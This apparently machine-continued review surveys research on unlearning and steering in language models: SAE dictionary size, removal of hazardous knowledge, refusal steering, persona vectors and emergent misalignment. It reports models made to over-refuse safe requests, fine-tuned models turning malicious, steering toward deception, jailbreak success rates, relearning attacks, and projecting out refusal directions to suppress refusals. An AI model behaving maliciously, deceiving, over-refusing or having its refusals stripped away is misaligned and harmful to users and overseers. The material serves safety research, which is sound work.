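Saha and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between erasing too little and erasing too much. Erasing a broad category by name reduced the share of pictures that still belonged to it by only 8–11% on average, relative to the original model. Erasing an object by name reduced recognisable pictures of it and its variants by 63–75%, but it also reduced recognisable pictures of everything else, including other members of its category, by 27–42%.

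The breadth of a target's name therefore doesn't reliably predict what the intervention will affect. A developer who erases "fraud" by name should test whether the model can still produce phishing messages, and one who erases fake bank messages should test whether it can still produce genuine alerts. Failing to erase a category's members may be less of a problem in language models that unlearn from a set of examples, because the examples can include the members as well as the category's name.

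Expanding a broad name into its members worked best, but it relied on WordNet, which lists most everyday objects. Someone would have to build a similar list for scams and keep updating it, because scams change quickly. The intervention could miss any kind of scam not on the list, much as erasing "food" left the image generator able to draw pizza.

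## Do narrower features make unlearning in language models more selective?

Language model researchers have mostly studied this question by comparing SAE dictionaries of different sizes, since larger dictionaries contain narrower latents. If narrower latents make it easier to remove one concept without affecting related ones, unlearning should be more selective with a larger dictionary.

### Forgetting one author at a time

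Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, each with a profile and a set of questions and answers. Because the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from the benchmark. The experiment had four steps:

1. They fine-tuned four models on the profiles: GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, with 117 to 774 million parameters, and Llama 3.2 1B, with about a billion.
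2. For the layers of each model, they trained SAEs of five sizes, from about 4,000 to 64,000 latents.
3. For each author to forget, they scored every latent by its average activation on that author's texts minus its average on the retained authors' texts.
4. They took the 50, 100, 200 or 500 latents with the highest scores and weakened them while the model ran. The top latent kept about 2% of its activation, and the lowest-ranked of those chosen kept all of it.

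They summarised each result with a selectivity ratio:

S = (rise in loss on the author to forget + ε) / (rise in loss on retained authors + ε)

The tiny constant ε, 0.00001, prevents division by zero. A ratio of 1 means that the intervention hurt both groups equally, and a ratio of 3 means that it hurt the target three times as much. The averages over all layers were:

| Latents | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
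|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

In GPT-2 Large, unlearning with the smallest dictionary hurt performance on the retained authors almost as much as on the target author, while the largest dictionary was far more selective. Llama's selectivity ratio doubled with the larger dictionary, and GPT-2 Small's fell slightly. Selectivity also varied by layer, but with no consistent pattern. Hatua and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries help mainly in larger models. Model width doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-2 Small scored 2.17 with 21 latents per dimension and GPT-2 Large scored 5.18 with 26.

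They suggest that larger dictionaries help when they give the target and the retained authors different latents. To test this, they measured overlap as the number of latents active on both groups divided by the number active on either, so an overlap of 1 means the two groups use exactly the same latents. Consistent with this explanation, overlap among the 2,048 highest-scoring latents fell from 0.90 to 0.47 in GPT-2 Large as the dictionary grew, and rose from 0.89 to nearly 1 in GPT-2 Small.

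The other two models fit this pattern less well. GPT-2 Medium ended with slightly less overlap than GPT-2 Large but a much lower ratio. In Llama, overlap rose from 0.91 to 0.95 between 4K and 16K latents while the ratio also rose, and the largest dictionary had the best ratio of all with an overlap of 0.74. The cutoff of 2,048 latents makes overlap hard to compare across dictionary sizes, because it covers half of the smallest dictionary and about 3% of the largest. But counting every live latent doesn't remove the mismatch between overlap and ratio. Llama's overlap then dropped from 0.84 to 0.34 between 8K and 16K latents and barely changed afterwards, while its ratio kept climbing from 4.35 to 6.06.

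### What the ratio hides

A ratio can rise because the model forgets more or because the intervention has a weaker effect overall. Hatua and colleagues also report the effects on forgotten and retained authors separately, as rises in perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a value of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In each cell below, the first number is the rise for the forgotten authors and the second is the rise for the retained ones.

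| Latents | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 94.3, 42.1 | 17.5, 7.0 | 20.6, 12.7 | 8.2, 3.0 |
| 16K | 30.6, 14.5 | 9.8, 3.8 | 193.8, 54.1 | 34.3, 9.5 |
| 64K | 18.3, 10.3 | 3.4, 1.4 | 108.7, 21.7 | 132.7, 23.8 |

In GPT-2 Medium, forgetting shrank by four-fifths as the average ratio rose. Even that rise is doubtful, because the ratio calculated from these median-based figures is 2.5 for the smallest dictionary and 2.4 for the largest. The average of 3.48 in the earlier table has a 95% interval of ±0.86, and a few runs that barely affected knowledge of the retained authors could have raised it.

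GPT-2 Large forgot 44% less with 64K latents than with 16K, but the damage to retained authors fell by 60%. In Llama, forgetting grew sixteenfold and damage eightfold. Whether a developer should prefer Llama's largest dictionary therefore depends on how bad the damage is compared with a missed case, and a 24-point increase in perplexity on retained authors is a lot of damage. A fairer test would adjust the strength of each intervention until the damage to retained authors was equal, then compare the forgetting. Hatua and colleagues instead used the same strength setting and the same numbers of latents throughout, although 500 latents are 12% of the smallest dictionary and less than 1% of the largest.

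The experimental setup also makes it hard to attribute the gains to narrower latents. Hatua and colleagues trained the SAEs only on the retained authors, so no latent had learned to represent the author to be forgotten. The selected latents presumably represented things like a country or genre that appeared more often in that author's texts. The intervention also replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, which are probably less accurate for authors the SAE never saw. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore be due to reconstruction error, and running the models with the SAE inserted but no latents suppressed would show how much.

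The strength of the sparsity penalty also changed with dictionary size. The penalty averages activity over all latents, and for the GPT-2 models its weight also shrinks as the dictionary grows. By that formula, the same total activity is penalized 256 times less in the largest GPT-2 dictionaries than in the smallest, and 16 times less in the largest Llama dictionaries than in the smallest. Since the sparsity penalty drives splitting, training favored narrow latents less strongly in the larger dictionaries than their size suggests.

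An individual author is an unusual target for safety work because it is narrower than any kind of fraud. A developer who targets fake bank messages, for example, wants to stop messages that nobody has written yet. However, TOFU is a hard test of selectivity, because its creators generated all the author profiles in the same way. The intervention must distinguish, inside the model, the targeted authors from retained ones whose profiles share their style and format.

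### Training a dictionary for a narrow target

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argue that ordinary SAE training is badly suited to targets this narrow. Suppose an activation is a sum of uncorrelated parts, one for each concept. Under some simplifying assumptions, the reconstruction error is then

error = E₁(1 − C₁) + E₂(1 − C₂) + …

where Eⱼ is the average squared length of concept j's part, which they call its energy, and Cⱼ is the share of that energy that the SAE captures. Training gains most from capturing high-energy concepts, whatever their importance to the model.

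The researchers compared the strength of background and target directions in a small Qwen model. They found the three strongest directions in background text, removed them from the activations for the authors the model was meant to forget, and found the three strongest directions in what was left. The background directions had about 329 times as much energy, so capturing an extra 0.3% of the background lowers reconstruction error as much as capturing the whole target. A larger dictionary gives a narrow target a better chance of getting its own latent, but training still favors using latents for the background.

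Their method, SCALPEL, adds a loss to SAE training. They rewrote each author's texts with 16 templates and translated the results into other languages and back. The added loss is lower when different versions of the same author's texts activate similar latents, and when retained and background texts activate different ones. This resembles SAEParate, the image method that trains latents on concept labels. They chose latents by dividing each latent's average activation on the author's texts by its average on background text. For the top five latents per author, this ratio averaged 1.9 in an ordinary SAE and 24.5 with SCALPEL.

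The difference also showed in the models' behaviour. One score is the average probability that the model gives to correct answers about other authors, minus the average for the forgotten authors. In searches for the best settings on three small models, ordinary SAEs reached 0.07, 0.09 and 0.31, while SCALPEL reached 0.52 to 0.53 on all three. SCALPEL did about as well as RMU, which retrains part of a model to scramble its activations on the texts to forget.

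None of these dictionaries had more than 8,192 latents, and the ordinary SAEs were chosen from the same range of sizes. For a target this specific, training on labelled examples made a small dictionary selective, a stronger result than any Hatua and colleagues got by adding latents. But a developer has to know the target before training the SAE, and Zehavi and colleagues have not tested the method on hazardous knowledge.

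### Removing a hazardous subject

Experiments on unlearning hazardous knowledge usually target a whole subject, such as biosecurity. The standard test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers.

The first results were discouraging. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used two small Gemma models and SAEs of about 16,000 latents. They discarded latents that fired on more than about 1% of tokens in ordinary encyclopedia text, then selected the remaining latents that fired most often on papers related to bioweapons. They used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, to be sure that it knew the answers.

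One of their latents fires on text about natural selection and adaptation, and also on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, mainly on the correct answer. Setting the latent to zero left the model's probability for the correct answer above 0.99. When they instead forced it to about −20 wherever it fired, the model became just as confident in a wrong answer, and it got the question wrong in 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer choices. Zeroing a latent can therefore fail even when the latent is clearly related to the question, probably because other latents, and the part of the activations that the latents don't explain, carry the same information.

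Acting on a single latent removed only some of the hazardous answers. Acting on 10 to 20 removed many more, but hurt performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did. Farrell and colleagues thought wider SAEs with more specific latents might help, and left that for later work.

They also tried pushing the activation in the direction of a random latent whenever one of the chosen latents fired. This worked much worse in the newer Gemma model but just as well in the older one. In the older model, the chosen latents may have served mainly as detectors, with the push disrupting whatever the model was doing. How broadly such an intervention acts depends on when its latents fire, regardless of what their decoder directions represent.

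Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, built on the detector idea. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, works in three steps:

1. For each latent, they compare its average squared activation on the hazardous texts with that on ordinary ones. From the 5% or 10% of latents with the highest ratios, they take the 10 to 20 that respond most to the hazardous texts.
2. For each incoming text, they compute the share of tokens on which at least one chosen latent fires. They set a threshold that 95% of ordinary texts stay below.
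3. If a text exceeds the threshold, they force all the chosen latents to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise they leave the model alone.

On questions that Gemma 2 2B had answered reliably, the guardrail cut accuracy in biosecurity to 30%, close to guessing. RMU cut it to 50%, and Farrell and colleagues' method to 59%. Accuracy on other subjects stayed above 99%. When Muhamed and colleagues used the same kind of latents without the threshold, strong clamping also damaged the other subjects. Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing when to clamp.

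The other subjects were history, geography, computer science and human ageing, which left out ordinary biology, the harmless subject closest to the target. The cybersecurity test replaced computer science with biology, so it also left out the closest harmless subject. In another experiment, they searched a public catalogue of latent descriptions for "Biology" and used the top 20 results, and the method still beat RMU and Farrell and colleagues' method. Even a target as broad as all of biology can score well when the test doesn't measure damage to harmless biology knowledge.

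A different benchmark gives better evidence about whether unlearning spares closely related knowledge. Muhamed and colleagues made a model forget the Harry Potter books while keeping what it had learned from a fan encyclopedia about them. The model's score on questions about the books fell by 95%, and its score on the encyclopedia rose by 5%. Its ability to recite the books word for word fell by only 45%.

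Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, did test neighbouring subjects. They choose latents that fire much more often on hazardous texts than on harmless texts from the same field, and keep those whose total activation is at least three times as high. Their best settings considered 10 to 50 latents in each of several layers. They then retrain the model so that these latents stay quiet on hazardous texts while its activations on harmless ones stay the same. The change is in the weights, so the finished model runs without an SAE. Accuracy on hazardous questions and on school and college questions in the same field was:

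| Model and subject | Questions | Original | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | Hazardous | 68.3% | 34.5% | 30.9% |
| | Harmless | 76.8% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, biology | Hazardous | 55.3% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| | Harmless | 55.3% | 48.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, computing | Hazardous | 41.0% | 33.7% | 29.4% |
| | Harmless | 54.0% | 55.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, computing | Hazardous | 33.9% | 28.7% | 27.3% |
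| | Harmless | 39.0% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

In biology, RMU lowered the models' scores on harmless questions by 6.5 to 9 points, while CRISP lowered them by less than 3. In computing, the differences were small. CRISP did more damage on topics closer to the one being unlearned. When Ashuach and colleagues asked Llama to continue sentences on topics such as how antiviral drugs work, a grader's average fluency score fell from 1.24 out of 2 to 0.77 with CRISP and 0.56 with RMU.

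The labels of CRISP's target latents help explain this. They include viral infections, the spread of disease, vaccines and yellow fever, and none describes a weapon. Many are narrow, but they cover what doctors and students ask about as well as what a terrorist would. One Gemma latent had a label about flowers but also fired on texts about how viruses copy their genomes.

Narrowing the subject from biology to virology to one virus therefore doesn't necessarily help a developer isolate the harmful part. Each subject includes both harmful and harmless material, just as bank messages include both fake and genuine ones. CRISP separates the two better than RMU does, apparently because it compares hazardous texts with harmless ones from the same field and changes only the latents that differ. Ashuach and colleagues didn't compare broad latents with narrow ones, so their results don't show whether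 narrower latents would have done even better.

### Turning a latent down instead of off

A developer can choose which latent to suppress and how strongly to suppress it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared the two choices on Gemma 2 2B and a DeepSeek model. The concepts were classes in five labelled datasets, such as news topics, emotions and types of named entity.

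Full masking sets every latent that responds strongly to the target class to zero. Partial suppression takes into account that the same latent may fire at different typical strengths for different classes. The version that Fereidouni and colleagues propose first estimates how likely it is that an activation came from the target:

π = p(activation | target) / sum of p(activation | class) over all classes

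It then multiplies the activation by 1 − π. If a given activation strength is three times as common for sports as for all other news topics combined, π is 0.75 and the activation falls to a quarter of its value. Activations at strengths that are unusual for sports stay the same.

They scored each method by the drop in accuracy on the target class minus the average drop on the other classes, and measured the rise in perplexity as a sign of general damage. Two of the datasets show the pattern for Gemma:

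| Dictionary and method | Score, encyclopedia topics | Rise in perplexity | Score, named entities | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K, full masking | 0.19 | 5.64 | 0.26 | 3.87 |
| 16K, partial suppression | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 65K, full masking | 0.28 | 3.89 | 0.38 | 3.05 |
| 65K, partial suppression | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

A larger dictionary and partial suppression each raised the score by about a tenth, and the gains were additive. Partial suppression limited general damage far more than a larger dictionary did. Across all the SAEs and datasets, full masking was the worst of five methods in 36 of 40 comparisons. Larger dictionaries usually helped partial suppression, but in one comparison for emotions, the accuracy score fell from 0.27 to 0.23.

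This finding supports larger dictionaries better than the TOFU results do, because it comes from a bigger model and holds across several kinds of concept. It also weakens the case for always choosing narrow latents. If a broad fraud latent fires more strongly on scams than on advice about avoiding them, partial suppression could remove most of the scam content and leave most of the advice, making the broad latent act like a narrower target without a larger dictionary.

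The method needs labelled examples of both the target and its neighbours, and it can't help if both activate the latent equally strongly. Like TPP, the score subtracts one effect from the other, so it doesn't show how completely the method removed the concept. Fereidouni and colleagues tested everyday classes, none of them harmful.

### When the list of latents grows

A developer who acts on narrow latents will need many of them to cover a subject like fraud, but most of the methods above worked best with short lists. Farrell and colleagues found that acting on 10 latents did less general damage than acting on 20 or 50 for a similar amount of forgetting, and Muhamed and colleagues recommend 10 to 20.

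Zehavi and colleagues derive a limit on how far their intervention shifts background activations on average:

average shift ≤ α × (sum of the chosen latents' average background activations)

Here α is the strength of the intervention, and each latent's activation is multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. If every latent contributes 0.01, the limit is 0.1α for ten latents and α for a hundred. The real shift can be much smaller because latents may point in different directions and partly cancel. The limit also doesn't measure how a shift affects the model's answers, but it explains why each latent on a long list has to be more selective than each latent on a short one.

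In a guardrail with a threshold, a longer list of latents can instead lead to missed cases. Suppose each latent fires independently on 1% of ordinary tokens, about the most that Farrell and colleagues allowed. Suppose also that one kind of scam makes its own latent fire on 20% of tokens.

| Latents on the list | Ordinary tokens on which at least one fires | Tokens in the scam on which at least one fires | Gap |
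|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 27% | 17 points |
| 50 | 39% | 51% | 12 points |
| 200 | 87% | 89% | 3 points |

Muhamed and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary texts exceed it, which fixes the false-alarm rate however many latents are on the list. With 200 latents, however, the scam barely stands out and would often fall below the threshold. Giving each kind of scam its own threshold would avoid this, but the false alarms from the separate detectors would add up.

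Unlearning is also harder when requests arrive one after another. Muhamed and colleagues removed four batches of news articles in sequence, either by recalculating the latents' scores each time or by pooling the latents from every batch. Both approaches kept working, while methods that retrain the weights got worse with each request. However, four batches from the same news source are few compared with all the kinds of fraud. With SCALPEL, a developer has to retrain the SAE on all the targets or add a new intervention on top of the old one. Several authors in that experiment also shared latents, which kept the list of latents short but meant that removing one author could affect another.

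A model can also relearn knowledge it has unlearned. Interventions on activations leave the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who can switch off the SAE can recover it. Muhamed and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who can fine-tune the model through a company's interface but can't alter the guardrail. They trained the models on the hazardous questions themselves for ten rounds. The RMU model relearned quickly and ended up more accurate than the original model after the same training. With the guardrail active both during and after fine-tuning, accuracy stayed near chance until about the seventh round.

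Each removal in the experiment covered the whole subject, so the results don't show whether narrow removals are easier to undo. They might be, because a model that has lost only fake bank messages can still write fake parcel notices and describe what a bank's alerts look like, and it might need very few examples to learn to combine the two.

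## Are broad behaviours easier to steer than narrow ones?

While unlearning mostly targets what a model knows, steering more often targets how it behaves, such as whether it flatters users, refuses dangerous requests or makes things up. Behaviours can also be broad or narrow. A developer could steer a model towards honesty in general, towards admitting uncertainty, or towards using the words "I'm not sure".

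### From a general aim to an exact word

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built a benchmark to compare levels like these. It covers personality, sentiment and features of language, with eight targets at each of three levels. The first level sets what to express, the second how to express it, and the third an exact piece of text to include:

| Domain | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
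|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Autonomy | Present decisions as one's own choices | Include "self-authored" |
| Sentiment | Enthusiasm | Use celebratory emphasis | Include "hooray" |
| Language features | Redundancy | Restate a point at once in other words | Include "(i.e.," |

For each target, a language model wrote questions with two nearly identical answers, only one of which showed the behaviour. Xu and colleagues used these pairs to build steering vectors in three ways. DiffMean, the usual method, takes the difference between the average activations on the two sets of answers. PCA uses the direction along which activations vary most. RePS trains the vector to make the model more likely to give the answers that show the behaviour. Xu and colleagues chose the steering strength on separate examples and compared the results with ordinary prompting.

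GPT-4.1 mini graded each response from 0 to 4 on three things: the target behaviour, following the instruction, and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any one of them is low. Averaged over the three domains and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the scores were:

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
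| PCA | 1.68 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| DiffMean | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that control often gets worse at finer levels, but nearly all of the loss occurs between the second and third levels. DiffMean did equally well at the first two levels, and RePS steered personality better at the second level than at the first in all three models.

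The third level is also a different kind of task because it requires specific wording, such as "Hooray" or "(i.e.,". A steering vector pushes every token in the same direction, but "(i.e.," has to appear once, in a suitable place. Increasing the steering strength didn't solve this, and beyond a certain point it made the models less fluent and worse at following instructions. Phishing is a kind of fraud, and scammers can word a fake bank message in thousands of ways. A narrow safety target like this is therefore closer to the second level, where steering worked about as well as on the broad aims.

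The benchmark tests whether steering can add a behaviour, while safety researchers more often try to remove one. It also leaves out safety-critical subjects, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Dispositions and facts

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours of very different kinds in Llama 3.1 8B. For each one, they wrote five prompts that encourage the behaviour and five that encourage the opposite or something neutral, and combined them with 20 questions. They steered at layer 15, again with a difference between averages. GPT-4.1 then graded how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100:

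| Category | Example | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | A pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and formatting, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing, for instance, but was often worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

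Other researchers cite this study as evidence that abstract behaviours are easier to steer than specific ones. Neuroticism was easier to steer than Marie Curie, but Bas and Novak had ranked public figures as the most complex category and stock characters as less abstract than personality traits. Their explanation is that a vector can shift a disposition that affects everything the model writes, but can't supply facts, such as what Marie Curie discovered. By this account, deception should be easier to steer than knowledge of how banks word their messages, regardless of which is broader.

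The evidence for this ranking is shaky. Across steering strengths, stock characters and style cues reached higher peak scores than personality traits and misaligned behaviours. But coherence averaged only 49 out of 100 under steering, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance to the question fell to 44 from around 80. Some of the high trait scores may therefore come from answers that displayed the trait but ignored the question.

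### Directions that turn with the question

Using layer 15 for all 50 behaviours may also have made some of them look harder to steer than they are. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that the best layer varies a lot between concepts. They studied 20 concepts in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and searched for the best combination of layer and steering strength in up to 50 trials. They scored each trial by averaging its grades for concept expression and coherence.

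To explain why some searches took longer and ended with worse results, they introduced a measure called concept granularity. They calculate it as follows:

1. They write five pairs of prompts for a concept. One prompt in each pair asks the model to show the concept and the other asks for the opposite.
2. They combine each pair with 100 questions and subtract the activations for one prompt from those for the other. This gives 500 difference vectors at each layer.
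3. They measure how well these vectors agree, using the average cosine similarity. Within-question agreement compares only vectors for the same question, while overall agreement compares all of them.

The measure is then

granularity = within-question agreement / overall agreement

averaged over the layers. If both kinds of agreement are 0.6, granularity is 1, and the concept has much the same direction whatever the question. If overall agreement is only 0.5, granularity is 1.2. The prompts still agree about any one question, but the direction they agree on changes from one question to the next.

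This rotation is a problem for a single steering vector. If a concept's direction turns by 90 degrees between medical and political questions, the average of the two directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each. On either kind of question, steering along the average pushes the model as far in an irrelevant direction as in the right one.

Across concepts and models, the best score found tended to fall as granularity increased (correlation −0.46), and the number of trials needed to get within 5% of that score tended to rise (0.44, or 0.37 when Robertson and colleagues compared ranks). These relationships are moderate, with granularity accounting for about a fifth of the variation in the best scores.

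Concept granularity doesn't measure how broad a concept is, despite its name. Robertson and colleagues say in an appendix that high values correspond to specific concepts and low values to abstract ones, but their figures include clear exceptions. In each cell below, the first number is granularity and the second is the best score out of 100.

| Behaviour | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
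|---|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | 0.89, 72.7 | 0.73, 91.3 | 1.00, 84.6 |
| Constantly mentioning encryption | 0.91, 82.8 | 0.74, 90.0 | 1.01, 83.5 |
| Flattering the user | 1.00, 64.0 | 0.97, 84.8 | 1.06, 67.6 |
| Being evil | 1.18, 55.3 | 1.02, 79.8 | 1.19, 59.9 |
| Constantly mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge | 1.20, 61.4 | 1.06, 81.9 | 1.20, 66.1 |

Evil is one of the broadest behaviours on the list, but its granularity is almost the same as that of an obsession with one bridge, and evil was slightly harder to steer in all three models. Talking about encryption is narrow, but its direction is stable and it was easy to steer. A developer can't infer a concept's place in a taxonomy from its measured granularity, or the reverse.

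Rotation may still affect the choice of level. Robertson and colleagues suggest using several vectors, or one that depends on the context, for concepts whose direction rotates a lot. For evil, that could mean one vector for medical questions and another for political ones. The developer would then be using narrower interventions to pursue a broad aim.

### Strengthening refusal

A developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests can strengthen the features behind refusal. An early test of this with SAEs gave discouraging results. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal latents in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini by asking it how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 latents fired on at least two tokens of its refusal. The researchers set these candidates to high values on a sample of other prompts and kept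 the latent that most reliably increased refusals.

They then held this latent at 10 or 12 while the model answered every prompt:

| Setting | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| A system prompt about safety | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Latent held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
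| Latent held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The latent worked for many kinds of harm besides explosives, but it also made the model refuse safe requests and do badly at maths. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the knowledge and maths tests, so the lower scores came from wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, the steered model chose option C far more often than the other options.

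They repeated the experiment with a latent that makes the model talk about Western philosophy, and the damage was sometimes greater. The loss of ability therefore probably came from holding a latent at a high value on every token, not from anything specific to refusal. They proposed using larger dictionaries with finer latents, and steering only when a prompt looks suspicious. The guardrail for hazardous biology described earlier supports steering selectively, because it left other subjects almost untouched by acting only on texts above a threshold.

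Later work gives less reason to expect finer targets to help much. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, including responses to requests for help with crime, questions too vague to answer, and requests that assume the model has a body. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs close to perpendicular.

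Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. As Joad and colleagues increased the strength, the models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in much the same proportion whichever direction was added. The style of refusal did vary. One direction, for example, led a model to cite a policy, while another led it to ask for missing information.

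Removing a direction was more selective. Projecting out the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30–50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction built from all 11 kinds together suppressed refusal in every category.

A finding by Joad and colleagues suggests why: many kinds of refusal share a core set of SAE latents, while other latents are specific to a subject or style. For example, two kinds of refusal might have unit-length directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5, where the overlap is a shared component of length 0.71. Adding either direction adds the same amount of this component, so the model becomes more likely to refuse in general. Projecting out the first direction leaves 87% of the second's length, so much of the second kind of refusal can survive.

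Adding a narrow direction can therefore affect a broader range of behaviour than removing it. A developer who tries to increase refusals of phishing requests by adding a direction estimated from those refusals should expect the model to refuse other things too.

The shared part doesn't seem specific to one method of building the vector. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compares refusal vectors from three methods and finds that the dimensions that matter most for steering overlap significantly. Researchers have also tried to improve on choosing latents from a single Molotov cocktail prompt. *REINS* (2026) describes CorrSteer, which selects latents whose activity correlates with successful behaviour, but still needs examples in which the model refuses without steering.

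### Persona vectors and their side effects

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as steering directions for character traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts with only a plain-language description of the trait, then takes the same difference between averages at the layer where steering works best.

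A developer can subtract the vector while the model is running, or use preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The vector already supplies the trait during training, so the weights need to change less to produce it. Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether preventative steering also left refusal unchanged. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on data that encouraged either flattery or made-up facts, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows the results for the made-up-facts data. An attack succeeds if the model complies with a harmful request from HarmBench, a standard test.

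| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no steering | Attacks that succeeded, strength 3 | Expression of the trait, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector for making things up changed refusal far more than it changed its target trait. This side effect was welcome, but a developer who measured only the target trait and general knowledge would have missed it, because MMLU scores never varied by more than 2.1 points within a series of tests. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, MMLU scores showed severe damage. A single check for side effects is therefore not enough for either kind of steering.

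Steering against flattery had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another test fell slightly. In the larger Qwen model, one safety measure didn't change, a second improved, and on a third, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%.

The results don't prove that the two traits share a direction with refusal. Fine-tuning on made-up facts itself weakened refusal. Without steering, 61% of attacks on Llama succeeded after that training, compared with 8% after training on flattery. Preventative steering may partly have stopped the training from weakening refusal. Tang and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

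### Broad misconduct from a narrow fault

The best evidence for targeting broad behaviours comes from models that misbehave in many ways at once. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model trained on bad car maintenance advice, for example, answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

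They looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents:

1. They recorded the SAE's activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most.
2. They added each latent's direction to the original GPT-4o and checked whether its answers became misaligned. They kept the strength low enough that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
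3. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effects and subtracted their directions from the misaligned models, which made those models behave better.

The strongest of the ten latents, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, fires on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Most of the others relate to sarcasm or fiction, such as satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens this imitation because it makes bad car advice more likely, and the characters' other behaviour becomes more likely too.

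None of the ten latents is for misconduct in general. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase its factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did. Models trained on different kinds of bad data also misbehaved in different ways, and no single latent reproduced any of these patterns. A developer who wanted to prevent all the misconduct would probably need several of these latents.

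The toxic persona latent also shows that an intervention's label can be a poor guide to its breadth. The latent has effects across many subjects, even though a certain type of fictional character sounds like a narrow concept and the latent comes from a very large dictionary, where one would expect narrow latents.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering with single latents made previously aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these latents and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination, which fits the idea that the personas come from the original training text.

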